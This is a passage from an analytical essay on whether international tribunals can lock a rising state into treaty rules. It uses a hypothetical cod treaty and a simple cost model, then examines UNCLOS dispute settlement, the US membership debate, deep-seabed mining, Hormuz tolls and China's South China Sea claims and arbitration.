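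Ikenberry writes mainly about a leading state that accepts limits at the height of its power. The cod treaty depends instead on a weak state staying bound after it becomes strong. The argument can still work, but only if the treaty gives Norland something besides limits that it would lose by abusing the treaty, such as access to the other members' fish markets.

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, argue that an independent tribunal makes it more likely that others will detect a violation and label it accurately, which brings the violator material losses and damages its reputation. Governments accept this, they argue, because it makes everyone's promises more credible and the agreement more valuable in the long run. They describe the judges' position as "constrained independence" because states choose how to select judges and define their powers, and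 professional norms also restrain them.

Only half of this mechanism applies to reinterpretation. Norland announces its reading openly, so there is nothing to detect, but the tribunal can still label its conduct a violation. That ruling would make it much harder for Norland to claim plausibly that it is complying. How much this hurts Norland depends on the audience. If most other states are building trawlers themselves, a bad reputation over how it counts fish may do Norland very little harm.

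The law professors Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, take nearly the opposite view. They call a tribunal dependent if the states in a dispute appoint its members for that dispute alone, and independent if its judges have fixed terms and protected salaries and its jurisdiction is compulsory. They argue that dependent tribunals are more successful because they give states what they wanted when submitting the dispute. Independent judges may follow moral ideals or the interests of outsiders, and states will then avoid or ignore them. On this view, tribunals solve limited problems, such as a boundary dispute that both sides want to end, but do not change what states want. Posner and Yoo were therefore sceptical about the future of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner's *The Limits of International Law* (2005)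 argues more generally that states follow international law when doing so serves their interests, and that much apparent obedience is coincidence or a response to pressure.

The evidence in 2005 was mixed. Helfer and Slaughter point out that in Posner and Yoo's own comparison, the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body scored highest on both independence and effectiveness. Posner and Yoo reply that the European Court of Justice owes its success to European political and economic unification. That is hard to rule out, because the European courts have always worked among states that were integrating for other reasons. The WTO example has also weakened since 2005, because the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body and left it unable to hear appeals. Helfer and Slaughter also note that states keep creating independent tribunals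 and using them more. But according to Keohane and his co-authors, the share of eligible states accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction fell from 75 percent in 1945 to 31 percent in 1995.

If Posner and Yoo are right about which tribunals states obey, dispute settlement is less likely to lock in a treaty's rules. A tribunal that succeeds by serving the parties' interests at the time of the dispute will serve Norland's new interests too. It may settle the dispute well, but it won't protect the bargain made thirty years ago. Only judges who can rule against a strong state's present wishes can do that, and Posner and Yoo expect a strong state to ignore such judges.

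The constraints in Helfer and Slaughter's theory that let states stop a court from overreaching may also let a powerful state stop the court from ruling against it. Helfer has argued that existing controls on tribunals are sufficient, citing growing acceptance of their jurisdiction. Opinio Juris' *Competition and Control* (2008), a reply to him, treats effective controls as necessary for courts to produce sound law at all.

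### Putting a price on reinterpretation

A simple model combines these arguments, using numbers made up for illustration. Let *B* be Norland's gain from counting only landed fish, minus the harm from protests and lost goodwill it would face even without a tribunal. Let *p* be the chance of an adverse ruling and *C* Norland's loss from such a ruling. Norland reinterprets the rule when *B* is greater than *p* times *C*.

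| Illustrative situation | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 | The old rule holds |
| Larger gain | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 15 | Norland reinterprets |
| Small gain, with an opt-out declaration | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 3 | Norland reinterprets |
| Modest gain, with cheaper defiance | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | Norland reinterprets |

The tribunal adds 12 to Norland's expected loss from reinterpretation, which is enough to stop it when it would gain 8 but not when it would gain 15. As Norland's fleet grows, each tonne of uncounted fish becomes easier to catch and sell, so the gain, *B*, will tend to rise while the tribunal's effect stays the same. An opt-out declaration immediately removes most of the protection. Judges might still decide that the exemption doesn't cover the dispute, but a gain of 3 is now enough to make reinterpretation worthwhile.

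*p* is the chance that somebody sues multiplied by the chance that the judges agree with them. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, *p* is 0.6. Suppose Norland becomes the main buyer of its neighbours' exports and the chance of a suit falls to 0.4. Then *p* falls to 0.3 and the expected loss from reinterpretation falls to 6, although neither the law nor the judges have changed.

*C* can rise or fall as a state grows stronger. A state that loses a case can comply with the ruling or defy it, and will presumably choose whichever harms it less, so *C* is the smaller of the two harms. Growing power usually makes defiance less harmful, since fewer states can retaliate. The last row of the table shows this case, where Norland's gain is the same as in the first row but the rule fails. But if Norland has come to depend on the treaty's other benefits and *C* rises to 40, the rule fails only if the gain exceeds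 24, so it survives even a gain of 15.

The model leaves out the benefit to Norland of winning. With a 0.8 chance of a suit and a 0.75 chance that the judges rule against it, Norland has a 0.2 chance of a favourable ruling. If such a ruling is worth 10 to Norland, it adds 2 to the expected gain from trying. Norland will then reinterpret whenever *B* is above 10, instead of above 12. A tribunal whose judges might well accept the new reading could make reinterpretation more attractive than it would be with no tribunal.

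### What would tell the theories apart

Much of the disagreement is about what happens to *C* as a state grows stronger. Ikenberry's argument implies that *C* rises as the state becomes more involved in the institutions around it. If Goldsmith and Posner are right, *C* stays low for a state that nobody can coerce. Researchers can't observe *C* directly, but the theories also differ about things they can observe.

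One difference between the theories is where they expect a growing state to reinterpret the rules. If tribunals matter, it should concentrate on questions that it has exempted from their jurisdiction. If only interest matters, it should reinterpret the rules wherever the gain is largest, whether or not the question is exempt. But governments tend to exempt the questions they care about most, so both theories can predict the same pattern. Better evidence would come from an exemption that a state chose before it had any prospect of becoming strong.

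How a state behaves after losing a case is also informative. If Helfer and Slaughter are right, the loser should face consequences even if the winner is weak, and should at least sometimes narrow its claim. Sceptics would expect a strong state to comply mainly when it has to give up little or when a powerful government backs the winner. The most revealing cases are those where a weak state, with little outside help, wins a ruling that requires a strong state to give up a lot.

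Governments would not try to avoid a tribunal if its rulings did them no harm. Keohane and colleagues observe that the Reagan administration felt obliged to withdraw from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction instead of ignoring the Nicaragua judgment, and that this hurt it politically at home. But the United States still pursued the policy that the court had condemned.

Commitment models predict that a slowly growing state will advance in small steps, while a sudden jump in its capability will bring open defiance or withdrawal. If the tribunal has an effect, the steps should stop before a neighbour would find it worthwhile to sue, so there would be few cases or none. But a tribunal that everyone ignores also has few cases, so the number of cases alone can't show whether the tribunal has an effect. To find out, researchers have to look at the bargains that states strike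 under the threat of litigation.

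## How the law of the sea settles disputes, and the American argument over joining

UNCLOS is a compromise between coastal states, which wanted the fish, oil and minerals off their shores, and naval and shipping powers, which wanted their vessels to keep moving through the same waters. The convention gives a coastal state a territorial sea up to 12 nautical miles wide and, beyond it, the resources of an exclusive economic zone. In return, foreign ships may cross the territorial sea in *innocent passage*, which means passage that does not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. In straits that connect open waters, they have *transit passage*, a stronger right that the bordering states may not impede or suspend. Foreign states also keep the freedoms of navigation and overflight in the exclusive economic zone.

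President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. But as Groves recounts, he announced in March 1983 that the United States would follow the convention's "balance of interests" on navigation and overflight. It would also recognise other states' rights in the waters off their coasts, as long as they recognised American rights there.

The dispute system was part of the same negotiation. In *Military Activities in the UNCLOS Compulsory Dispute Settlement System*, Damrosch (2016) explains that negotiators tied compulsory jurisdiction and its exceptions to concessions on other parts of the treaty. The United States was a leading advocate of both compulsory jurisdiction and letting states exclude military activities from it.

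### From an exchange of views to a binding ruling

Part XV of the convention, *Settlement of Disputes*, sets out the procedure in Articles 279 to 299. When two parties disagree about what the convention means or how it applies, they must first exchange views on how to settle the matter. They may negotiate or agree on conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and issues a nonbinding report. If they have already agreed on another peaceful method, they must try it first. If that agreement also rules out any further procedure, neither can go to court.

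Once these attempts fail, either party can start a case alone. Article 287 offers four forums: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the International Court of Justice, an ordinary arbitral tribunal, and a special arbitral tribunal for technical subjects. A state can declare at any time which forums it accepts. If both parties have accepted the same forum, the case goes there. If their choices differ, or one party has never chosen, the case normally goes to ordinary arbitration, so a state cannot avoid a case by declining to choose a forum.

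The judges or arbitrators decide for themselves whether they have jurisdiction. While the parties are still setting up an arbitral tribunal, the sea tribunal can issue urgent temporary orders if it thinks the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction. Under Article 296, the final ruling binds only the parties to the dispute. But no UNCLOS body can force a state to comply, as The Straits Times' *Can Iran legally impose tolls on the Strait of Hormuz?* points out. The comment *International Law Adrift* also describes a worrying trend of major powers refusing to take part in proceedings.

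### Which disputes stay out of court

Article 297 automatically excludes some subjects from compulsory jurisdiction, and Article 298 allows a party to exclude others by making a declaration.

| Subject of the dispute | Can one party obtain a binding ruling alone? | What remains if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, overflight, cables and pipelines | Yes | |
| A coastal state's control of fishing in its exclusive economic zone | No | Conciliation in a few serious cases |
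| A coastal state's refusal or suspension of foreign marine research | No | Conciliation, within limits |
| Sea boundaries, historic bays and historic title | Yes, unless either party has opted out | Conciliation in some cases, but not if ownership of land is also in dispute |
| Military activities | Yes, unless either party has opted out | Negotiation |
| Law enforcement against foreign fishing or research in the zone | Yes, unless either party has opted out | Negotiation |
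| Matters the UN Security Council is handling | Yes, unless either party has opted out | The Council's own procedure |

The fishing exception is wide. If Norland's trawlers fished only in Norland's own exclusive economic zone, its neighbours could not make it defend its catch figures before a tribunal. Navigation disputes, however, are subject to compulsory settlement by default, which supports the American argument for joining.

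The opt-outs have two features that matter for lock-in. A state can make the declaration when it joins "or at any time thereafter", so a party that becomes powerful decades later can still withdraw categories of dispute from the judges, except for cases already under way. The declaration also limits the state that makes it. Under Article 298(3), a state that excludes disputes over military activities cannot sue another party over such activities without that party's consent.

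By Damrosch's count, fewer than 25 of the 168 parties to UNCLOS had ever invoked the military exception, wholly or partly, by 2016. But they include China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, the four permanent members of the UN Security Council that have joined the treaty. The states most able to contest navigation rules at sea have therefore kept military disputes over those rules out of court.

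### Reservations, amendments and leaving

The convention generally prohibits reservations, as UNCLOS Debate's *Argument History* notes, so a state cannot join but opt out of transit passage. When a state signs or joins, Article 310 allows it to declare how it understands the text, but the declaration may not change the text's legal effect. Many governments have used these declarations to record the reading they prefer.

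Amending UNCLOS is slow. UNCLOS Debate's *Alone on a Wide Wide Sea*, an extract from an article in favour of American membership, describes two routes. A party can ask the UN Secretary-General to circulate a proposal, which fails if any party objects within 12 months, or half the parties can agree to hold an amendment conference. Either way, two thirds of the parties must ratify an amendment (114 if there are 170), and a party that does not ratify it keeps the old terms. Article 316 makes an exception for amendments that deal only with mining in the international seabed, which bind every party one year after three quarters of the parties ratify them.

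A party therefore has good protection against formal amendment of the navigation rules, but much less against the other parties reinterpreting the existing text, which is the danger American officials usually describe.

A party can also leave on one year's notice under Article 317, without giving reasons. It must leave the whole treaty, so a government escaping the navigation rules would also give up its treaty rights to offshore resources, although it could still claim many of them under custom. A country with a long coast would therefore give up a lot by leaving. An opt-out declaration sacrifices much less and keeps the disputes the government cares about most away from judges.

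### The case for joining

The American fear that customary law will change rests partly on history. *Alone on a Wide Wide Sea* argues that the United States shaped the law of the sea after 1945 without a serious rival, because the Soviet Union also had a large navy and wanted the same freedoms, whereas China wants more coastal control. Other coastal states may find China's arguments useful for purposes such as protecting the marine environment or watching for terrorists and smugglers.

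Supporters add that a country outside the treaty, besides lacking a vote and standing, cannot nominate anyone to the commission that reviews claims to the outer continental shelf. UNCLOS Debate's *Customary international law is no longer sufficient to protect U.S. interests* collects statements by supporters, some of which give examples of the danger of relying on customary law. In July 1994 Malaysia said transit passage was so new that its status as custom was doubtful. Thailand has adopted the view that foreign navies need a coastal state's consent to hold exercises in its exclusive economic zone. Some coastal states near important straits treat the convention as a contract that gives passage rights only to states that have joined.

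Joining would remove this last objection, because the United States would then have whatever rights the treaty gives its parties. Thailand's objection would remain, because Thailand is itself a party and its objection is about what the text means.

### Patrols, protests and the case against

Opponents answer that the United States already has these rights. Groves points out that most of the articles on the high seas and the territorial sea repeat two 1958 conventions, which the United States joined. In 1983 the American delegation rejected the "package deal" argument, under which a state must either accept all of UNCLOS or give up every right in it. The delegation said that the parties to a treaty cannot agree among themselves to reduce the rights of states outside it.

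The informal alternative to membership is the Freedom of Navigation Program, which the Carter administration set up in March 1979. American diplomats protest maritime claims that the United States considers excessive, and the armed forces then act as though the claims had no legal effect. For instance, an American warship may enter a country's territorial sea without asking permission, even if that country requires foreign warships to ask. Each protest or voyage serves partly to record an American objection, because silence could count as acceptance of a new rule of customary law.

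According to Groves, the Navy carried out hundreds of these operations against the claims of 47 countries between fiscal years 1993 and 2010. Most attracted little attention, but some have been dangerous. In 1988, a challenge to a Soviet claim in the Black Sea led to the "Black Sea Bumping" incident. Supporters of UNCLOS cite the risk to crews and the political harm as reasons to be able to argue from the treaty as well, though few want to stop the patrols.

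In a 1993 policy review, the Pentagon concluded that customary law, protests and patrols had preserved the basic freedoms "with acceptable risk, cost and effort". It also credited its program of protests and patrols with helping to curb excessive claims. But the Pentagon was judging its own program and had no comparison group of coastal states that faced no patrols. It has since supported joining the treaty.

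The remaining objection is that membership would expose the United States to tribunals. One opponent quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *Evidence* predicts that adversaries would present military activities as environmental harm, for example by suing over the effect of naval sonar on whales. Supporters reply, in UNCLOS Debate's *Dispute resolution mechanisms in UNCLOS do not threaten U.S. military action*, that the Defense Department reviewed the law and found no undue liability risk to American forces.

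### How far custom has drifted since 1982

Supporters of joining have long warned that the opportunity was about to pass. Groves quotes Admiral William Schachte, who said in 1995 that this might be "our last opportunity" to lock in navigation rights, and notes that the Vice Chief of Naval Operations gave the Senate a similar warning in 2007. The United States did not join after either warning, and the main navigation rules have survived. In 2026 experts still generally regarded the convention's rules as customary law, according to The Straits Times.

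Many governments dispute parts of those rules, but much of the disagreement is old. Damrosch lists 18 states that have made declarations about warships in the territorial sea. On military exercises in the exclusive economic zone, she contrasts declarations by Brazil, India, Malaysia, Thailand and others with those of states such as Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Because states make these declarations when they sign or join, the declarations mostly record how a government first read the convention rather than a later change of mind. Most also come from parties, so membership did not produce a shared reading of the most contested question.

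The number of American patrols is a poor measure of drift, because it can rise when other states make more claims or when Washington decides to challenge more of the existing ones. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many states took each side in 1982 and how many do now, weighted by how much each state uses the sea. Without one, the safest conclusion is that custom on navigation has changed less than supporters feared, while the old dispute over foreign military activity has continued.

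Growing naval power may also make a state more interested in free navigation. Feinman describes how 11 Chinese and Russian ships sailed near the Aleutian Islands in August 2023. Alaska's two senators condemned the voyage, but the Pentagon noted that the ships had stayed in international waters and posed no threat. A strong protest would have been hard to reconcile with America's own patrols. A government that sends its fleet far from home needs the same freedoms, even if it wants tighter rules near its own coast.

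None of this shows that custom would have been as stable on its own. The United States has relied on custom while nearly every other country accepted a written text with the same rules. That text gives foreign ministries a common reference point and discourages them from inventing new claims. Some of the stability that Groves credits to American sea power and custom may come from UNCLOS, in which case the United States has benefited from a treaty it did not join.

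### Whether a tribunal could hear the disputes

The Navy worries most about disputes over military activity in other countries' exclusive economic zones. In 2004 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended joining the convention with a declaration that excluded all the Article 298 categories. Under the committee's text, each party alone decides whether its activities are "military activities", and no one can review that decision. The State Department also treats intelligence gathering at sea as military for this purpose, according to UNCLOS Debate.

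If the United States joined on these terms and a coastal state then blocked an American surveillance ship in its exclusive economic zone, Article 298(3) would prevent the United States from suing over a dispute of the kind it had excluded unless the coastal state agreed. *Alone on a Wide Wide Sea* says that a member could use the compulsory procedures "offensively" against claims that limit military mobility, but that is largely wrong for a country with this declaration.

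The United States might still have a narrower route. The tribunal in the 2016 South China Sea case asked whether the dispute itself concerned military activities, not whether a state had used its armed forces in the background. Under that test, the United States might argue that a dispute over a foreign law requiring warships to ask permission concerns legislation rather than military activities. But to win that argument it would need a narrow definition of "military activities", which other governments could then quote in cases against American ships.

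The United States could also withdraw its declaration before suing. Argentina did so in October 2012, then took Ghana to the sea tribunal over the *ARA Libertad*, a naval training vessel detained over a claim by Argentina's creditors. The tribunal upheld the ship's immunity. Withdrawing a declaration helps only against a state that has no military exclusion of its own. On Damrosch's 2016 list, Brazil, India and Malaysia had none, while China, Russia and Thailand had one. The United States could therefore, in principle, have brought such a suit against India but not China, and only by giving up its own exclusion.

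Opponents of joining, by contrast, fear that judges would ignore the American exclusion. In a 2007 newspaper article that Damrosch cites, Jack Goldsmith and Jeremy Rabkin argued that the clause letting each state judge for itself whether the exclusion applies amounts to a forbidden reservation, so tribunals would still make the final decision. The treaty's text supports them on this point, because under Article 288 a tribunal settles any dispute about its own jurisdiction.

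Damrosch replies that a tribunal is unlikely to abuse that power. In 2016 the arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff between opposing forces because they considered it "quintessentially military", even though China had not invoked the exception. They did rule on construction work that China had repeatedly called civilian. She therefore thinks an explicit public statement from Washington that its forces were engaged in military activities should put a dispute outside the tribunal's jurisdiction.

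A 2019 case makes this less certain. Both Russia and Ukraine were on Damrosch's list of states with military exclusions, yet the sea tribunal ordered Russia to release three Ukrainian naval vessels. To do so, it had to find that arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction, so the presence of warships on both sides was not enough to trigger the exclusion. The order was provisional, and Russia had weakened its case by describing the event as law enforcement. A careful American government could avoid describing its actions that way, but it could not be sure that the exclusion would apply.

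Joining would thus give the United States a court mainly for disputes over matters such as commercial navigation, undersea cables and the release of detained merchant ships. That would be useful, but the admirals who urged the Senate to approve the treaty cited other disputes.

### Mining the seabed from outside the treaty

The United States, a capable state that has not joined UNCLOS, is itself contesting one of the convention's rules. UNCLOS puts mining in the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, under the International Seabed Authority, which it created. Mining interest centers on the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized nodules on the sea floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years but has not yet adopted rules for commercial mining.

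The United States has never accepted the Authority's control. Congress passed its own licensing law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980, two years before the convention opened for signature. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under that law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, merged the reviews for exploration and commercial recovery in January 2026, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).

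The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. It has asked for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first application in 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American applications and existing rights in the zone cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining there. Some of these applications and rights overlap with areas that the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries.

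By autumn 2026 the permitting process was well advanced, but commercial mining had not begun. NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and on 30 September conservation groups sued, alleging that the agency had withheld material the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on the licence and the recovery permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

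Washington doesn't claim to be following the Authority's rules, so it isn't reinterpreting them in the sense of the cod example. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría's outlet, Mongabay, that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which states must exercise with reasonable regard for others. Even if the Authority's exclusive control has become custom, the United States has a fair claim to be a persistent objector, having opposed it since before 1982. The American position has stayed much the same for over 40 years, but companies may soon have the means to act on it.

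The convention's judges cannot hear a case against the United States, because Part XV is open only to parties and a few others the convention names. Members can respond indirectly. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes port controls, market restrictions and limits on subsidies, modelled on measures against illegal fishing. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental impact bind the United States anyway, and that the Authority's Council could ask for an advisory opinion.

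The same dispute has already produced a case within the treaty's own system. Two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority, which had begun investigating whether they were complying. They sued it before the sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026, in its first contentious case, the chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to give them information about the inquiries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The orders protect the companies' right to a fair procedure and do not endorse mining under American permits. But the same corporate group was using the treaty's court against the Authority while seeking a permit from the United States, which rejects the Authority's control.

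### A strait between two outsiders

The war that began in February 2026 between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other has put transit passage under much greater strain. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and demanded the right to charge ships. *Buying Out a Toll, or Paying One* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that in May Iran announced a new Persian Gulf Strait Authority, which requires every ship to get permission before passing. It also reports that parliament approved a law on 30 March setting fees of up to $2 million a voyage. But in August *Rethinking the Hormuz Toll Debate* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) described the fees as still under consideration in parliament, and reporters for The Straits Times could not confirm whether Iran had collected any.

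Iran signed UNCLOS in 1982 but never ratified it. When it signed, it declared that transit passage was part of a bargain, so only parties to the treaty could claim it. The United States, which is also not a party, says that transit passage is customary law and binds Iran. Mohamed concludes that no court can hear the dispute.

Iran's theory would not justify a toll even if it were correct. Where transit passage does not apply, ships still have a right of innocent passage through the strait that Iran may not suspend, and Article 26 of the convention allows charges only for specific services to a ship. The post on EJIL: Talk!, which is more sympathetic to Iran, suggests that the countries that use the strait could help pay for safe navigation. The United States has not been entirely consistent either. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Legal differences between US, Iran actions in Strait of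 Hormuz*, President Trump suggested a 20 percent fee on cargo in return for American protection, then abandoned the idea.

Wartime conduct is weak evidence of peacetime custom, and whether the tolls change the law will depend on how other states react. American membership would have weakened Iran's stated reason for denying American ships transit passage, but it would not have let the United States sue Iran under the convention, because Iran is not a party. Oman, on the other shore of the strait, has been a party since 1989 and was not on Damrosch's list of states with military exclusions. If Oman began charging merchant ships for passage, another party could take it to a tribunal, but the United States could not, because it has not joined.

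## What China did as a member of the sea treaty while its navy grew

China ratified UNCLOS in 1996, about a decade after its navy began to plan for more than coastal defense. Its navy now has more ships than any other. China resembles Norland in the cod treaty more than any other party to the convention does.

Two Chinese readings of the law of the sea have caused most of the disputes. China says foreign armed forces need a coastal state's consent for activities such as surveillance in that state's exclusive economic zone. It also says it has "historic rights" in the South China Sea beyond the zones UNCLOS provides. A tribunal has ruled on historic rights but not on military activities, so China's record allows a rough comparison between a question judges decided and one they did not.

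### Ships and claims in order of date

Ku's *The Rise of China* cites a 2021 report that put the Chinese navy at more than 350 vessels, and gives China's official military spending as about $229 billion in 2022. Spending had grown every year since 2008. China had no aircraft carriers when it joined UNCLOS. It commissioned its first in 2012, its second in 2019 and its third in 2025.

Civilian patrol ships matter more in these disputes than aircraft carriers, because China usually enforces its claims with patrol ships while its warships stay over the horizon. In *International Law as a Driver of Confrontation*, Chubb uses the yearbooks and newspapers of China's maritime agencies to trace how the country acquired this patrol fleet.

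| Date | Ships and patrols | Claims and legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | No aircraft carriers | China ratifies UNCLOS and issues rules on foreign marine research |
| 1998–1999 | Government funds 14 fisheries ships and 13 large patrol ships | New law claims an exclusive economic zone and reserves "historic rights" |
| 2004–2005 | First new large patrol ships enter service | |
| 2006 | Regular patrols begin in the East China Sea | China opts out of compulsory jurisdiction for several kinds of dispute |
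| 2007 | Patrols extend to the whole South China Sea | |
| 2011 | Last of the 13 large patrol ships enter service | |

China had stated both claims in writing before it had the ships to enforce them. Several statistical studies date the start of its more forceful conduct in the South China Sea to 2007, five years before Xi Jinping came to power.

### Foreign military activity in the exclusive economic zone

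UNCLOS has no express rule on who controls military surveillance or exercises in the exclusive economic zone. According to the book chapter *Military Activities*, some naval powers think they may operate in another state's zone essentially as they would on the high seas, while some coastal states think different rules apply.

Chinese lawyers rely on Article 58(3), which requires foreign states in the zone to have "due regard" to the coastal state's rights and to follow laws it adopts in accordance with the convention. UNCLOS Debate's *Playing by or Playing with the Rules of UNCLOS* includes the American reply that China is reading into the article a power the drafters explicitly rejected. The book chapter argues that the convention gave neither side general priority, so each must respect the other's rights in the particular circumstances. On that view, better evidence of the drafters' intent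 might not settle the dispute.

China took its restrictive view while it was weak. In the negotiations of the 1970s it favoured a 200-mile zone, while it feared the Soviet Union and wanted to build opposition to outside navies in East Asia. In June 1996, a month after ratifying UNCLOS, it issued rules on foreign marine research. According to Chubb, these rules gave new political authority to its long-held opposition to military reconnaissance. Several states with smaller navies also wanted limits, including Brazil, India, Malaysia and Thailand, and Damrosch lists their declarations. In 1958 India had proposed banning military bases on the continental shelf, but the proposal lost by 31 votes to 18.

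As China grew stronger, it became more willing to enforce a view it already held, so its reading is a poor example of a rising state changing its mind about a rule. In 2000 it authorised its patrol agency to take "necessary measures" against foreign research, which mostly meant following American reconnaissance ships. From 2002 the agency also intercepted ships, including two Russian ships in May 2002 and warships from three countries in 2004. In March 2009 Chinese vessels physically forced the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* to stop its work off Hainan island.

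No tribunal has ruled on this dispute, because the United States is not a party and China has exempted military activities. Chinese writers have also used American non-membership to argue against the US position. The legal scholar Zhang Haiwen, for example, called it unfair for a country that had not ratified the convention to argue about its interpretation. This argument is legally weak, but Chinese writers could no longer make it if the United States joined.

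### Has a larger fleet changed China's view?

States with strong navies have always wanted freer rules at sea, according to *Military Activities*, so China might be expected to move towards the American reading as its fleet grows. Its operations have moved some way in that direction. In 2014 a Chinese intelligence ship watched an American-led naval exercise from inside the American exclusive economic zone off Hawaii, and China's defence ministry defended the ship's presence as lawful. The 2023 voyage near the Aleutian Islands, which Feinman describes, also fits the American reading.

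However, China can defend these operations without giving up its view that the coastal state decides what foreign forces may do in its zone. The United States doesn't require permission, so a Chinese ship off Hawaii is following the coastal state's rules. Chinese surveillance in the zone of a state that does require consent would be better evidence that China acts against this view. In 2019 India's naval chief said his forces had told a Chinese research ship to leave India's zone near the Andaman Islands, and that it had left. But UNCLOS requires the coastal state's consent for marine research, so the incident is weak evidence about military activity.

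China has not announced a new legal position. In July 2026 its foreign ministry was still complaining about the military presence of "external countries" in the South China Sea (China Military, *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of South China Sea*, 2026). China seems to want freedom for its own ships far from home and control over foreign ships near its coast. It can have both as long as the American government does not object to surveillance or exercises in its own zone.

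### How a map of islands became a claim to waters

China marks its claims in the South China Sea with a dashed line around most of the sea. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government published the line in 1947 on a map whose title means "Location Map of Islands in the South China Sea". Chubb argues that the line originally claimed only the islands inside it. By the mid-1980s, after states had adopted UNCLOS, the routes of Chinese survey ships showed that China had become interested in waters near the line.

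The 200-mile zone that China supported in the negotiations helped its rivals by giving Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Brunei strong claims to waters that China was only starting to think about. Ling Qing, the head of the Chinese delegation, recalled realising this in 1976, when a foreign delegate gave him calculations of how the zones would divide the resources. He said that by then China was too committed to its position to change it.

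In a 1998 law, China claimed the zones that UNCLOS allowed and reserved unspecified historic rights. This is closer to the kind of reinterpretation that lock-in should prevent, because Chinese law first reserved these rights after China had joined the treaty. China's argument differs somewhat from Norland's about the word "catch", because China claims that older rights survived alongside UNCLOS rather than citing a word in it that grants them. The convention's preamble does leave matters that the treaty does not regulate to general international law. But UNCLOS does regulate fishing and drilling in the exclusive economic zone, by reserving both for the coastal state.

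### The opt-out of 2006 and the confrontations that followed

In August 2006 China opted out of compulsory jurisdiction over several kinds of dispute, including those about sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. Some observers think China was preparing for a more forceful policy. Less than a year later, Vietnamese ships blocked a Chinese oil survey near the disputed Paracel Islands. Chinese patrol ships came to escort the survey and, after a standoff, repeatedly rammed the Vietnamese ships until they left. According to Chubb, ramming had not been part of earlier Chinese survey operations in the area.

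Chinese diplomats also pressured foreign oil companies that had contracts with Vietnam. BP suspended a survey in the Nam Con Son Basin, about 150 nautical miles off southern Vietnam, and in 2008 BP and ConocoPhillips withdrew from a $2 billion project there. The basin lies well beyond any boundary China could plausibly have won under its own preferred method. Closer to the Spratly Islands, where China had a better legal claim, ExxonMobil received only routine warnings from junior consular officials and went ahead.

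Chubb takes this contrast as evidence that China was trying to protect its claims where UNCLOS made them weakest. An internal report recommended a greater presence to "maintain the dispute". But the basin was already producing gas, so China may have pressed hardest where the resources were more certain.

The sequence fits the theory that a rising state will be most assertive on questions it has kept away from judges. It is not a clean test, because China had already received some of the new patrol ships when it opted out and had good reason to expect more disputes. The government also thought its exemption covered more than it did. According to Chubb, many Chinese officials and scholars were completely surprised when the Philippines brought a case in 2013.

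### How the tribunal found jurisdiction

The Philippines began the case on 22 January 2013. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration*, China rejected it in a diplomatic note that August and never appointed a representative. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in The Hague, provided staff and facilities, but five arbitrators appointed for this case decided it. Because China stayed away, it lost its chance to help choose them, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, who was Japanese, appointed four of them. Chinese officials later cited this as a reason to distrust the result.

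Under UNCLOS, a state cannot stop a case by refusing to appear, but the arbitrators must confirm that they have jurisdiction. China published its objections in a position paper, which the arbitrators considered at a separate hearing. They ruled on some of the objections in October 2015 and left the rest for the final award.

China first argued that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, a subject outside UNCLOS. The arbitrators answered that they could decide what waters a reef would give its owner without deciding who the owner was. China also argued that the case concerned sea boundaries, which it had excluded in 2006. The arbitrators reasoned that asking whether a state has any zone in a place is different from drawing a line between two overlapping zones.

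The third obstacle was China's exclusion of disputes over "historic title", which the tribunal interpreted as a claim to sovereignty over waters. China had kept the meaning of its dashed line vague for decades, so the tribunal had to work out what China was claiming from its behavior, including its statements that other states could navigate freely. It concluded that China was claiming rights to fish and oil instead of sovereignty, so the exclusion did not apply.

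Part of the tribunal's jurisdiction also depended on which Spratly features count as islands, a disputed question it had to decide first. If even one large Spratly island had its own 200-mile zone, that zone would overlap with the Philippine one, and China's boundary exclusion could have blocked several of the remaining claims.

### What it decided and what it left alone

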